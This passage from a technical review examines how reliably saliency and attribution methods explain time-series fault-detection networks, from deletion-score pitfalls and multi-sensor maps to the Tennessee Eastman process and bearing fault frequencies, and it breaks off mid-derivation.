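The choice of baseline makes a large difference even on photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports tests of ordinary Integrated Gradients on 500 images with three baselines. On a faithfulness score where higher is better, the method got 0.16 with a black image, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the picture.

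In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2025) propose two ways to change the input representation so that zero has a meaning. Both leave the trained network unchanged and add a conversion step in front of it, so that existing methods can explain the converted input. The first subtracts the window's minimum from every reading and stores that minimum in an extra slot, so that the conversion step can recover the original readings. On household appliance data, where the minimum does mean "off", this removed the spurious highlights over idle stretches. The second replaces each reading with its change from the previous one, so that a flat stretch becomes a row of zeros. On a heartbeat recording, the map then concentrated on the beat. Neither method helps with the stuck probe, whose readings, minimum and changes are all zero.

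Another fix is to use many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from real data. For a machine, the natural choice is healthy recordings at the same speed and load, and in the toy formula this gives the stuck probe the correct credit. This seems the most sensible default for maintenance, although the map then shows how a window differs from those particular recordings, which someone has to choose.

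### Signals that no machine produces

The inputs on the path from the baseline to the window can be as strange as the baseline. With a zero baseline, as Jang and colleagues point out, every step on the path is the same window scaled down, with its timing unchanged. The training data may not have included anything like these inputs, so the network's gradients there may not mean much. Using a healthy baseline doesn't remove this problem. If its vibrations are half a cycle out of step with the window's, the two cancel halfway along the path and the signal is flat.

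Jang and colleagues address this by keeping randomly chosen stretches at their real values while scaling down the rest, and averaging over many such choices. On the hospital records, this raised the cumulative score from 0.342 to 0.366, a small gain given the spread of 0.021 on each figure.

Deletion can be worse, because setting scattered time steps of a vibration trace to zero creates sudden jumps, which can resemble the impacts that a network is trained to detect as bearing damage. The fault probability might even rise. A fall is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that deletion removed evidence of the fault or only that it made the input unlike the training data.

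Retraining after deletion deals with the second possibility. The tester removes the highest-scored readings from every window in the training and test sets, trains a new network on the altered data, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random deletions. The new network is trained on windows with gaps, so gaps in the test set are no longer unfamiliar inputs.

But the result is about the new network. It measures how much information about the fault the highlighted readings carried, not whether the old network used them. If the old network relied on one of two redundant sensors, the new one will switch to the other and stay accurate, and a faithful map will seem to have failed. The test also needs a new training run for each method and each amount deleted. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025)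 reports in its review of earlier work that Turbé and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this by including altered inputs in the original training. The test then uses the same network that the map explains, but this doesn't help with a network already installed in a plant.

### Deletion scores that depend on the class

In their 2025 study, Baer and colleagues mainly found a problem with deletion scores. They used four public datasets: FordA and FordB (engine noise, 500 time steps), Wafer (sensor readings from chip making, 152 steps) and ElectricDevices (household power use, 96 steps and seven classes). Deletion is one of the few tests available for FordA and Wafer because, as Menadjiev and colleagues note, no one has marked where the evidence lies in them.

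They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Test accuracy ran from about 70% on ElectricDevices to over 99% on Wafer. They then explained 300 windows per class with five methods:

- gradient saliency
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the window
- Integrated Gradients
- Gradient SHAP, a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients
- occlusion, which replaces part of the window and records how far the output moves

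They computed each map's degradation score by deleting 2% of the window at a time, up to 50%. They repeated this with six kinds of replacement for the deleted values, including zeros, random noise and a local average, and with nine constants from −2 to 2.

The overall averages looked familiar, with Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP tending to score highest and plain gradients often doing no better than a random ranking. But scores could differ by class. For InceptionTime on FordB, those three methods did well on class 1, while their scores for class 0 clustered tightly around zero.

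To account for this, Baer and colleagues subtract half the gap between the two classes from the average score. When the two classes have equal numbers of windows, the adjusted score works out to the score of the worse class. On FordA with zeros as the replacement, none of the ten combinations of network and method had an adjusted score above 0.005, so for one of the two classes the test did not separate even the best maps from a random ordering.

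Changing the replacement values changed the assessment of the same maps. For occlusion on the Wafer dataset, the two networks' adjusted scores were 0.013 and 0.016 with zeros, and −0.367 and −0.419 with random noise.

This probably happens because a network learns to associate certain values with certain classes. If a run of zeros resembles class 0, adding more zeros will never lower the probability of class 0, however good the map is. In maintenance, a network may well treat a flat, average recording as healthy. Deleting with zeros could then work as a test of the maps for its alarms but not for its healthy predictions, and results from a test set of mostly healthy windows would be of very little use for judging the alarm maps. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting scores for each class and using several replacement values that push the prediction in different directions.

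### Synthetic data with a known answer

These results could still mean that the maps really are worse for one class. To check, researchers can build recordings with evidence planted at known positions. They then measure localisation, which is whether the high scores fall on that evidence. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for such tests, offers several measures of localisation, from the share of the total score that falls inside the planted region to whether the single highest score does. A 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues uses a similar approach with many sensors at once.

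Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, ran both kinds of test on the same maps. Each recording was 150 time steps of random noise with a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend added at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's strength (1 or 2, lasting 60 steps) or only in its length (30 or 60 steps, at strength 2). This gave eight datasets, each with 1,000 training and 300 test recordings. They again trained ResNet and InceptionTime, and all the networks were at least 90% accurate except InceptionTime on pulses of different strength, which reached 72%. They made the maps with gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

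The overlap with the planted pattern was better for class 1, the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. Here are the results for ResNet on sine waves of different strength, with zeros as the replacement:

| Method | Overlap, weak wave | Overlap, strong wave | Degradation score, weak wave | Degradation score, strong wave |
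|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

An overlap of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients on the weak wave has the best maps in the table by the degradation score but the worst by overlap. Across recordings, the two scores were nearly unrelated, with rank correlations from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

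Overlap scores can mislead too, because a network may not use all of a planted pattern, as both Jang and colleagues and Baer and colleagues point out. On the raised-level datasets, the maps seemed to concentrate on the moments when the level changed. Those moments are enough to detect a raised level, but a map that highlights only them gets a poor overlap score. A network could also classify a wave as weak because it found no strong one anywhere, and the evidence for that is spread over the whole window. The same must often be true when a network classifies a machine as healthy. Still, the experiment shows that a high deletion score is weak evidence that a map has found the fault, and deletion scores are the only kind available for most real recordings.

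### Changing the network or the noise

Other tests leave the highlighted readings alone. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, collected six scores for time series and ran them on nine explanation methods, in 729 experiments:

| Score | Procedure | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity | Replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compare the maps | The map depends on what the network learned |
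| Faithfulness | Replace the highest-scored readings with the data's average, either singly or as a connected stretch | The network needed those readings |
| Inter-class sensitivity | Compare the maps for the most and the least likely class | The map is specific to a class |
| Robustness | Add small random noise to the window and record the largest change in the map | Tiny disturbances don't redraw the map |
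| Intra-class stability | Compare maps of different windows from one class, allowing for shifts in timing | Similar cases get similar maps |
| Localisation | Check whether the highlights fall inside segments that people labelled | The map agrees with the labels |

The first five used two convolutional networks and six public datasets. Localisation used recordings from an electric screwdriver, in which a network had to label every time step.

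No method did well on every test. Grad-CAM was the most sensitive to class and matched the screwdriver labels almost perfectly. Its faithfulness was above average when Löffler and colleagues replaced single readings, but comparatively low when they replaced connected stretches. Gradient saliency passed the sanity test but was among the least robust to noise. Integrated Gradients also passed, but gave similar maps for the most and least likely classes. Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens Grad-CAM with a modified gradient, often produced similar maps after the weights were randomized, which means that much of what it highlights must come from the input alone.

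The sanity test is easy to pass. Löffler and colleagues tested maps made of random numbers, and these passed because two random maps never look alike. In one case the random maps also got a fairly high faithfulness score of 0.57.

Training also affected how faithful the maps were. On FordA, networks trained with different regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data) were within about 1% of each other in accuracy, but their maps differed strongly in faithfulness. A plant that retrains its model with a new setting can't assume that earlier checks on the maps still apply.

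Löffler and colleagues advise checking faithfulness and sanity first, which still seems right, but later work casts doubt on their ranking of methods. They rated Integrated Gradients below average on faithfulness, whereas the 2025 study of real datasets put it near the top. Part of the difference may arise because deleting points with positive and negative attributions can have opposite effects on the prediction, which cancel out. Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence, so its deletions all push the prediction the same way. When Jang and colleagues kept the signs in Integrated Gradients and deleted the most positive points first, the share of unchanged predictions fell from 97.4% to 85.5%, a better result than that of any specialised method they compared.

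Robustness to noise can also be a misleading test of a map. If a slight change in the input makes the network's prediction jump, a faithful map should change sharply too. A map can also be stable because it ignores the input.

The remaining test compares maps from separately trained networks. Löffler and colleagues mention a version that trains one network with a particular window and another without it, then compares their maps for that window. If the maps agree, they reflect something in the data and not an accident of one training run. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, in which case both maps are right.

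### Overlapping windows

A monitoring system usually slides its window along the recording, so the same knock in a bearing may appear near the end of one window, in the middle of the next and near the start of a third. The map should mark it the same way each time. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) tested this on five datasets of single-channel recordings, including power demand and heartbeats. They placed each recording at the beginning, middle and end, in turn, of a four-channel window two-thirds longer than the recording, and filled the rest with random noise. They then compared how the maps ranked the recording's time steps across the three positions.

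They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the five datasets, the average τ for Integrated Gradients was between 0.05 and 0.19 on a convolutional network and between 0.03 and 0.32 on a transformer, a network that weighs all time steps against each other. The maps for the same recording were therefore largely unrelated when its position changed.

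On an LSTM the figures were much higher, 0.77 to 0.95, because the maps gave most of the importance to the latest time steps regardless of what those steps contained. Ismail and colleagues had measured this fading of importance at earlier steps in 2019. A map that brightens towards the end ranks the steps of a recording in the same order wherever the recording lies, so a useless map can be consistent, just as it can be stable.

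In a second experiment they swapped the informative channel with one of the noise channels and trained new networks, so this also tested agreement between retrained models. The Integrated Gradients maps for the convolutional network again agreed poorly, with τ between 0.07 and 0.25.

The paper does not report its networks' accuracy, so some of the disagreement may come from networks that had not learned the task well. The definition is also strict, since a moment's importance can legitimately change with its surroundings. Here, though, the surroundings were only noise, and a technician watching a live display would probably find it hard to trust highlights that move as the window slides.

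### Pictures have the same problem

Heatmaps can be hard to check on images too. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Jia, Zhao and Li audited heatmaps for images of silicon wafers, sorted into nine defect patterns, in which each pixel shows whether a chip passed or failed. They trained four kinds of image network three times each. They used Grad-CAM for three kinds and Attention Rollout for the fourth, a vision transformer. Attention Rollout follows the weights the network uses to pass information between patches of the image.

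The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 0.21 for the transformer with Attention Rollout and 0.43 to 0.53 for the networks paired with Grad-CAM. This ordering held in every training run. RISE, which treats the network as a black box and tries thousands of random masks, scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on all four networks. This suggests that the weak scores came more from the pairing of network and method than from the networks themselves.

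The Grad-CAM maps also show why stability is not enough to tell whether a map is right. One network's maps had a nearly identical blob in the upper-left corner for all nine defect patterns. Another network had the highest typical stability of the four, around 0.99 out of 1, but the correlation between its highlights and the defective chips was 0.015. Although these two networks were equally accurate, their maps seldom highlighted the same quarter of a wafer.

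Jia and colleagues then repeated the test with the deleted pixels blurred instead of set to zero. The transformer went from best to second worst, at 0.69, and the network with the upper-left blob became the best, at 0.56. They argue that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the network to recognise, so the test penalises a map that located the cluster precisely.

The second set of pictures was photographs of manufactured objects with the defects outlined by hand. The transformer's maps overlapped these defects more than any other network's, but they were the least faithful of the four by the deletion test with zeros.

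## Can a map name the sensor as well as the moment?

When a window has dozens of channels, an engineer needs to know which sensor to look at as well as when. An ordinary Grad-CAM map can't identify the sensor, because the first layer of a one-dimensional convolutional network has already merged the channels.

Suppose a filter one time step long gives oil temperature and exhaust temperature a weight of 1 each. If either temperature is 3 units above normal and the other is normal, the filter's output is 3. Other filters may tell the two cases apart, but Grad-CAM adds all the feature maps into one series, so the map still doesn't show which sensor was responsible. Plotting software often draws this series as one coloured band across all the sensor traces, which a reader can easily take to mean that every sensor mattered.

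Gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients do score every sensor at every time step, but the scores can be wrong about the sensor. If $A_k$ is the output of filter *k* in the first layer and $W_{k,j,c}$ are its weights, then

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{t,c}} = \sum_k \sum_j W_{k,j,c}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(t-j)}$$

The last factor measures how much the output depends on filter *k* around time *t*, and it is the same for every sensor. Only the weights differ between sensors, and they stay fixed after training. With a single filter one step long, the map would be a time profile multiplied by a sensor profile, and the sensors would rank in the same order at every moment. A real network has many filters, so the ranking can change over time. But if training leaves some weight on an irrelevant sensor, the map will tend to highlight that sensor whenever it highlights a relevant one.

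### Right moment, wrong sensors

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, found this pattern in a large test where the informative cells were known. Each artificial recording had 50 sensors and 50 time steps of random signal, such as plain noise or noisy sine waves. As in their 2019 experiment, they raised certain cells for one class and lowered them for the other. In some layouts, the informative cells formed a block that stayed in the middle of the window or moved between recordings. In others, a few sensors were informative most of the time, or most sensors were informative for a few steps. Ten layouts and seven kinds of random signal made 70 datasets.

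They trained four kinds of network on these data: an LSTM, an LSTM with the attention mechanism from their 2019 paper, a temporal convolutional network (designed to cover long sequences) and a Transformer. They then ran ten explanation methods, including plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. As a control, they randomly shuffled the scores in maps from these methods. They reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy, to rule out poor maps caused by a network that had learned nothing.

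Because they had generated the data, they could replace deleted cells in their deletion test with fresh values from the same random process. This kept the altered windows similar to the training data, which is harder to do with real recordings.

The methods generally found the informative time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to almost every sensor. Recall across sensors was therefore very high and precision very low. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method did. For the LSTM, deleting the highest-scored input cells reduced accuracy about as fast as deleting cells at random.

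Ismail and colleagues did not determine the exact mathematical cause. The weights in the first layer are plausibly part of it. This could apply to LSTMs and Transformers as well as convolutional networks, because they too begin by multiplying all the sensors at a time step by a shared table of weights. If so, some of the maps may have been faithful. A network can be slightly sensitive to a noise channel while relying mainly on the informative ones, and a gradient that shows this sensitivity is correct. But whether a map is faithful makes little difference to a mechanic looking at 50 highlighted sensors.

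The researchers also gave the same recordings to an image network, which treated each table of sensors and time steps as a picture. Its maps separated the informative cells from the rest much better. Maps were also clear when the researchers rearranged each recording into one long series, but became hard to interpret again with two or more series in parallel. They warned against concluding that engineers should treat sensor data as images, because accuracy often falls. Another reason for caution is that the block layouts placed the informative sensors next to each other, which suits square image filters but may not happen in a real table.

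### Scoring time and sensors separately

Because the maps were good at finding the moment, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the time steps first and the sensors afterwards. Their method, Temporal Saliency Rescaling, works on top of any existing method:

1. Compute an ordinary map of the window, for example with plain gradients.
2. Set every sensor to zero at one time step, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This total is the step's time score. Repeat for every time step.
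3. For each time step whose score exceeds a threshold, set one sensor to zero, compute the map again, and add up the changes in the same way. This total is the sensor's score. Repeat for every sensor.
4. Multiply the time score by the sensor score to get the final value of each cell.

A sensor therefore no longer gets credit just because another sensor is informative at the same moment. On the temporal convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the block moved between recordings. The best unrescaled method reached 0.344 and 0.288 in these two cases. The maps were still far from perfect, even though the data were much simpler than data from a real machine. Rescaling did not help SmoothGrad, probably because its gradients already contain added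 noise.

The description of step 3 is ambiguous. In the text, the algorithm masks the sensor at the time step in question, but in the formula it sets the sensor to zero throughout the window. If software follows the formula, each sensor has the same score at every step above the threshold, and the map is again a time profile multiplied by a sensor profile. For a fault that appeared first in oil pressure and later in exhaust temperature, the map would highlight both sensors at both times.

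Masking with zeros also brings back the problem of the stuck probe, whose frozen readings would again get a score of zero.

The main drawback is computing time. For a Cessna window of 2,048 time steps and 15 sensors, step 2 needs 2,048 extra maps. If a tenth of the time steps pass the threshold and the software masks each sensor separately at each one, step 3 needs another 3,075. With Integrated Gradients and 50 intervals, one rescaled map would take about 260,000 forward and backward passes. A technician might accept that for one disputed alarm but not for every flight.

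### Networks that keep the sensors apart

Another approach is to build a network whose feature maps keep a row for each sensor. The simplest way is to slide each filter along one sensor at a time, but then no filter can compare two sensors.

In *XCM*, Fauvel, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two kinds of filter in parallel on the raw window. One kind reads a single sensor, the other reads all the sensors together, and a later layer combines their outputs. Grad-CAM gives a map of time steps by sensors for the first kind and a single series over time for the second. Neither branch shortens the recording, so the maps do not need stretching to match it. XCM also had the best average rank for accuracy among the classifiers they compared on 30 public datasets, so it was competitive even with one branch keeping the sensors separate.

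They tested the maps on a small set of 20 recordings, each with two channels and 100 time steps, using half for training and half for testing. Both channels were sine waves, and one class had a square pulse in the first channel from step 60 to step 80. XCM's map highlighted steps 63 to 76 of that channel, an overlap of 0.65 with the true position. The two-stage network that Assaf and Schumann designed for the same purpose in 2019 had an overlap of about 0.4.

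In both networks, the map also had high values at regular intervals on the second channel, which was the same in every recording and so could not help tell recordings apart. Fauvel and colleagues considered this harmless because the pattern was uniform. That seems too lenient for a test of whether a map can identify the sensor, especially with only two to choose from.

The likely cause is that Grad-CAM averages each filter's derivatives over all time steps and all sensors, so all sensors share one weight for that filter. Suppose there are two sensors and a filter's output is 4 for both, but the class score depends only on its output for the first sensor (average derivative 1 for the first and 0 for the second). The shared weight is 0.5, so both sensors score 2. Averaging separately for each sensor would give 4 and 0.

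Bohne and colleagues, for example, still use XCM's maps, but their signals have only one channel, so the maps don't need to distinguish between sensors.

### When the evidence is in the comparison

Per-sensor filters work well as long as each sensor can be judged alone. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when it can't. Each channel held star brightness curves joined end to end, with foreign patterns inserted. In the easy version, one class had the pattern in two channels and the other class had none. In the hard version, both classes had foreign patterns and differed only in whether the patterns occurred at the same moment in two channels, so no single channel was enough to tell the classes apart.

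The 10-channel experiment measured each network's accuracy and how well its map picked out the planted patterns. A map score of 1 is perfect, and a random map scores about 0.02.

| Network and map | Accuracy, easy | Map score, easy | Accuracy, hard | Map score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters, CAM | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Per-sensor filters, CAM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
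| Assaf and Schumann's network, Grad-CAM | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Rearranged input, dimension-wise CAM | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

The first row shows the loss described at the start of this section. An ordinary network classified 95% of the easy recordings correctly, but its CAM was little better than chance at finding the pattern because it gave every channel the same score. Per-sensor filters almost solved the easy version. On the hard version they failed to classify the recordings, so their map could not show the pattern.

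This supports the 2020 benchmark's conclusion that mixing the sensors makes them hard to recover afterwards. It also limits the benchmark's conclusion about keeping sensors fully apart. A network could find the evidence in the benchmark one sensor at a time, so the test could not expose the weakness of keeping them apart. That weakness matters for machines, because the Cessna's cracked baffle showed up as two temperatures moving together.

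The last row is Boniol and colleagues' own method, whose network receives the window with the sensors in several orders at once. With temperature, pressure and flow, the orders would be (temperature, pressure, flow), (pressure, flow, temperature) and (flow, temperature, pressure). Each filter covers all the sensors in an order, so it can compare them, and its weights belong to positions in the order instead of to particular sensors. Each order gets its own CAM.

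To find out which sensor matters, the software shuffles the order of the sensors many times (100 in their tests) and records the CAM each time. If the value at some time step stays about the same wherever temperature is placed, temperature is not important there. If the value changes a lot with temperature's position, it is. The score is

$$\mathrm{dCAM}_{t,c} = \mathrm{Var}_p\big(\bar M_{c,p}(t)\big)\cdot \mu(t)$$

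where $\bar M_{c,p}(t)$ is the average CAM value at time *t* with sensor *c* in position *p*, and $\mu(t)$ is the overall activation at that time. The variance identifies the sensor, and $\mu(t)$ suppresses moments that did not matter.

The method does worse than per-sensor filters on the easy version because it must infer from the shuffles what the filters provide directly. It also scales poorly. On the hard version with 60 channels, roughly the size of the Tennessee Eastman plant, accuracy on the star data fell to 55–64%, where guessing gives 50%, and the maps scored at or near chance. On a second dataset, the maps did better at that size, scoring between 0.22 and 0.46. At 100 channels, they failed on both datasets. Applying the method to the plant would also require a new network, because the method can't explain one that takes the window in its usual form.

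The method has a useful internal check, because the network classifies every shuffled version of a window and should give the same answer each time. Boniol and colleagues found that when the network classified few of the shuffled versions correctly, the map was usually poor, although classifying many correctly did not guarantee a good map. In a plant, software could warn the engineer when the answers disagree, without knowing where the fault is.

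### Fifteen sensors on a Cessna

For the Cessna flights, Wei and colleagues instead used LiteInception, a network that mixes all the sensors in its first layer, and combined four explanation methods in the hope that their errors would not coincide. For each of 19 fault types, they applied gradient saliency, occlusion, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to 30 correctly classified flights. They added up each sensor's scores over each flight, averaged the totals over the 30 flights, and listed each method's top five sensors. They treated a sensor that appeared in all four lists as a high-confidence suspect.

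The four methods shared at least one sensor for 17 of the 19 faults. This is much more than chance. If each method had picked five of the 15 sensors at random, most faults would have had none in common. But the shared sensors say little about the particular fault:

| Sensors in all four lists | Faults |
|---|---|
| Main battery current and cylinder 2 temperature | rough running; engine seal, tube or bolt; baffle plug |
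| Cylinder 2 temperature only | engine failure; cylinder compression; problem noticed by the pilot |
| Second voltage reading only | baffle rivet; baffle screw; idle or engine speed problem |
| None | intake tube, bolt or seal; intake gasket |

Only five of the 15 sensors appear in any unanimous list, and the battery current and the temperature of cylinder 2 each appear for nine faults. A mechanic who saw these two highlighted could not tell a rough engine from a missing baffle plug. The methods may all be highlighting sensors that this network relies on in general, rather than those that distinguish a given fault.

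Wei and colleagues explain the battery current as a reflection of engine load. But the current also depends on the battery's charge and on which lights and radios are on, so the network may have learned something about how the aircraft was being used. Neither the agreement between methods nor the physical explanation shows which of these the network learned.

The paper also includes Grad-CAM in its sensor ranking, but its Grad-CAM formula sums over all the feature maps and gives one value per time step. The paper gives no rule for dividing that value among 15 sensors.

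The methods agreed less about the moment. For a cylinder compression fault, occlusion placed the evidence in the first 9% of the flight, and the other three methods placed it after the first 22%. Wei and colleagues take the early segment as a sign that some mechanical faults leave a trace soon after the start, which could support early warning, but only occlusion supports this reading and the other three methods contradict it. Some of the intervals are also too wide to help. For an idle or engine speed fault, Integrated Gradients marked everything from 5% to 99% of the flight. The threshold keeps only the highest-scoring tenth of the time steps, so the high scores must have been scattered over almost the whole recording.

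As a further check, they added random noise to the most confidently classified flight of each type. For an intake gasket leak, the network's confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and then to 0.34 as the noise increased, and all four maps became more diffuse. This shows only that the maps change when the prediction does, though they present it as evidence that the maps reflect what the network relied on. Because the noise affected all the sensors, the test can't show that the highlighted ones mattered more than the rest. The intake gasket leak is also one of the two faults for which the four methods had no sensor in common.

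Wei and colleagues had earlier cut the sensors from 23 to 15, which raised accuracy at naming faults from 70% to 78% in a comparison without extra training data. They sensibly dropped the outside air temperature, for example, because its link to faults could come from the season, although cylinder temperatures still vary with the weather. The network never received the eight dropped sensors, so the maps were bound to overlap with the 15 that remained, and this overlap is not the independent support for their choice that they take it to be.

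As a stricter test, someone could add a small, known drift to one sensor in healthy flights from the same data, train the network to detect it, and check whether the four methods identify that sensor. Wei and colleagues did not run this kind of test.

### The sensor that reacts and the part that failed

Even a map that correctly identifies the sensors the network used may point away from the fault. The Tennessee Eastman process shows this clearly because it is a simulation in which researchers know the cause of every fault. Its 53 variables are 41 measurements and 12 settings that controllers adjust, such as valve positions.

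*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) trained an LSTM to recognise the plant's faults and explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP estimates a variable's contribution by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other variables. The study averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each fault began, then normalised them to make the two methods comparable. The network recognised both faults in the table below with 99% accuracy. Fault 11 is a random variation in the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor, and fault 8 is a random variation in the composition of feed stream 4.

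| Variable | Fault 11, Integrated Gradients | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 8, Integrated Gradients | Fault 8, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 | −0.39 | 0.93 |
| Reactor cooling water flow (a setting) | 5.01 | 4.00 | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Reactor cooling water temperature, outlet | 2.11 | 0.65 | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Compressor work | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water temperature, outlet | 0.23 | 0.35 | −0.24 | 2.28 |
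| Stripper temperature | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.27 | −3.19 |

For fault 11, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both pick out the reactor's temperature and cooling. For fault 8, Integrated Gradients again picks out the reactor's cooling, but SHAP picks out the compressor and the separator, so an engineer would start looking in a different place depending on the method.

Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative here, because the variables it highlights strayed further from normal than those highlighted by Integrated Gradients. They reason that a disturbance shows most strongly close to its source, and that the control system absorbs it further away. But the scores describe the network, which may not use a variable even if it strays far from normal in the plant. Stream 4 also enters the plant through the stripper, so the stripper's temperature is close to the fault, yet SHAP gives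 it the largest negative score, which counts heavily against the diagnosis.

No map could have shown the cause of either fault, because a map can only distribute credit among the variables the network receives, and the plant has no sensor for either cause. The plant measures the cooling water's temperature where the water leaves the reactor, but not where it enters. It measures the composition of three streams, but not stream 4.

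The control system makes this harder. Suppose the incoming cooling water gets warmer. The reactor starts to heat up, and a controller lets more water through. If the controller works well, the reactor's temperature soon returns to normal, and the main remaining sign is an unusually high flow of cooling water. A network that learns to recognise the fault will rely on that flow, and a faithful map will highlight it. But the valve is working correctly, so a technician who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

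In fault 14 of the same plant, the valve itself sticks. Gravanis and colleagues found that the same three variables (the reactor's temperature, its cooling water temperature and its cooling water valve) were crucial for faults that affect the reactor, including warm inlet water, a sticking valve and changes in heat transfer. The network can distinguish these faults by how the variables move. The map shows only that the fault is in the reactor's cooling, not whether the valve is causing it or responding normally to it.

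Sometimes the variable that reacts is close enough to the cause to lead an engineer to the right place. When the plant loses its supply of reactant A, for example, the maps highlight the valve that controls that supply. The maps were therefore fairly good at finding the affected part of the plant, which is useful in a large site. Finding the cause within that part requires knowledge of the control loops, which the maps do not contain.

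The order of events might help identify the sensor, since a disturbance usually reaches nearby sensors before distant ones. Srinivasan, in *Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM) Based Explanations for Process Monitoring Results*, criticised the use of Integrated Gradients on process data for treating samples one by one and ignoring their order, and proposed Grad-CAM on a network with two-dimensional filters instead. An LSTM takes order into account, but averaging the scores over 100 samples removes it from the explanation. Keeping the time axis would not be enough, because an LSTM's gradients fade for the earliest steps in a window, and those steps would show which sensor moved first.

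## What happens when the fault shows as a frequency and not at a moment?

With a single vibration sensor on a bearing, there is no question of which sensor matters, but it is much harder to say when the evidence occurred. A crack is present for the whole recording, and engineers recognise it by the frequency at which a vibration pattern repeats.

### One crack, twenty impacts

A ball bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that usually stays still, and balls that roll between them. If the outer ring has a crack, every ball strikes it while rolling past. According to an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine, each strike excites the natural frequencies of the bearing and its housing, producing a short burst of ringing.

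The balls travel around the bearing more slowly than the shaft turns. Where a ball touches the outer ring it is momentarily at rest, and where it touches the inner ring it moves with that ring's surface. Its centre therefore moves at half the surface's speed, a step that *Derivation of Bearing Rotation Frequencies* works through. Multiplying the balls' rate of travel by their number gives the outer-ring fault frequency, which NI's *Calculate Characteristic Frequencies and Orders*, a guide from a maker of measuring equipment, lists alongside those for other faults:

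$$f_{\text{outer}} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_s\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of balls, $f_s$ is the shaft's rotation rate in turns per second, *d* is the ball diameter, and *D* is the pitch diameter, which is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. The contact angle $\varphi$ is the tilt of the line along which the balls press on the rings, and it is zero if they press straight outwards.

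If a bearing has 8 balls, a ball-to-pitch ratio of 0.2 and a contact angle of zero, and its shaft turns 25 times a second, the balls circle the bearing 10 times a second. They therefore hit a crack in the outer ring 80 times a second. In a recording with 64,000 samples a second, that is one impact every 800 samples, or 20 impacts in a window of 16,000 samples. The inner ring turns with the shaft, so each ball passes a crack there 25 − 10 = 15 times a second. That crack receives 120 impacts a second, one about every 533 samples.

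Real bearings have values close to these round numbers. NPTEL's *Signature Analysis of Common Rotor Faults*, an engineering lecture, uses a bearing with 8 balls and a ratio of 0.237, which gives 76 impacts a second at the same shaft speed. The formula assumes that the balls roll without sliding, and Decker and colleagues allow for real fault frequencies up to 2% away from the calculated ones.

Suppose a network recognises the outer-ring crack from its impacts, and a method produces a perfect map of what the network used. The map has 20 equally bright marks, 800 time steps apart. An inner-ring crack would produce the same kind of mark, only closer together. The map is therefore of some use, but the engineer still has to locate the crack by measuring the gap, converting it to a rate, and comparing that with the rates calculated from the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions. The gap also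 changes with the shaft speed, so at 900 revolutions per minute instead of 1,500, the same crack would leave 12 marks, 1,333 steps apart.

The evidence is in the gap between impacts, which a map cannot represent because it scores individual readings. If each impact is a single click and the network's output is the power at 80 Hz, the output grows with the square of the number of clicks in rhythm. Silencing one of 20 clicks leaves 19²/20², or 90%, of the power. Moving one click by 400 steps, without changing its size or shape, lowers the power further, to 81%, because that click now partly cancels the others.

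Maps of real bearings are much worse than the perfect one. The maps that Decker and colleagues called incomprehensible came from a network that had identified the fault correctly, on recordings with the same sampling rate and window length as this example.

### The map of a pure tone

Impacts happen at particular moments, but an unbalanced rotor shakes the machine smoothly at the shaft's rotation frequency, so no part of the vibration stands out from the rest. The mathematics for this case is short enough to give in full.

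Let the window contain a pure tone, $x_t = A\cos\omega t$, that completes a whole number of cycles in its *T* time steps. Let the model measure the power at that frequency by comparing the window with a cosine and a sine:

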